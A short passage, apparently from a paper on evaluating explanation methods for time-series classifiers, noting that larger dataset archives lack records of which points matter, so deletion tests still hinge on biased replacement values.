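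Larger archives would make such averages more precise and allow tests on long series. But most of their datasets, like the older ones, have only class labels and no record of which points matter. Deletion tests on them would still depend on the replacement values, and any bias in those values would be repeated across hundreds of datasets.
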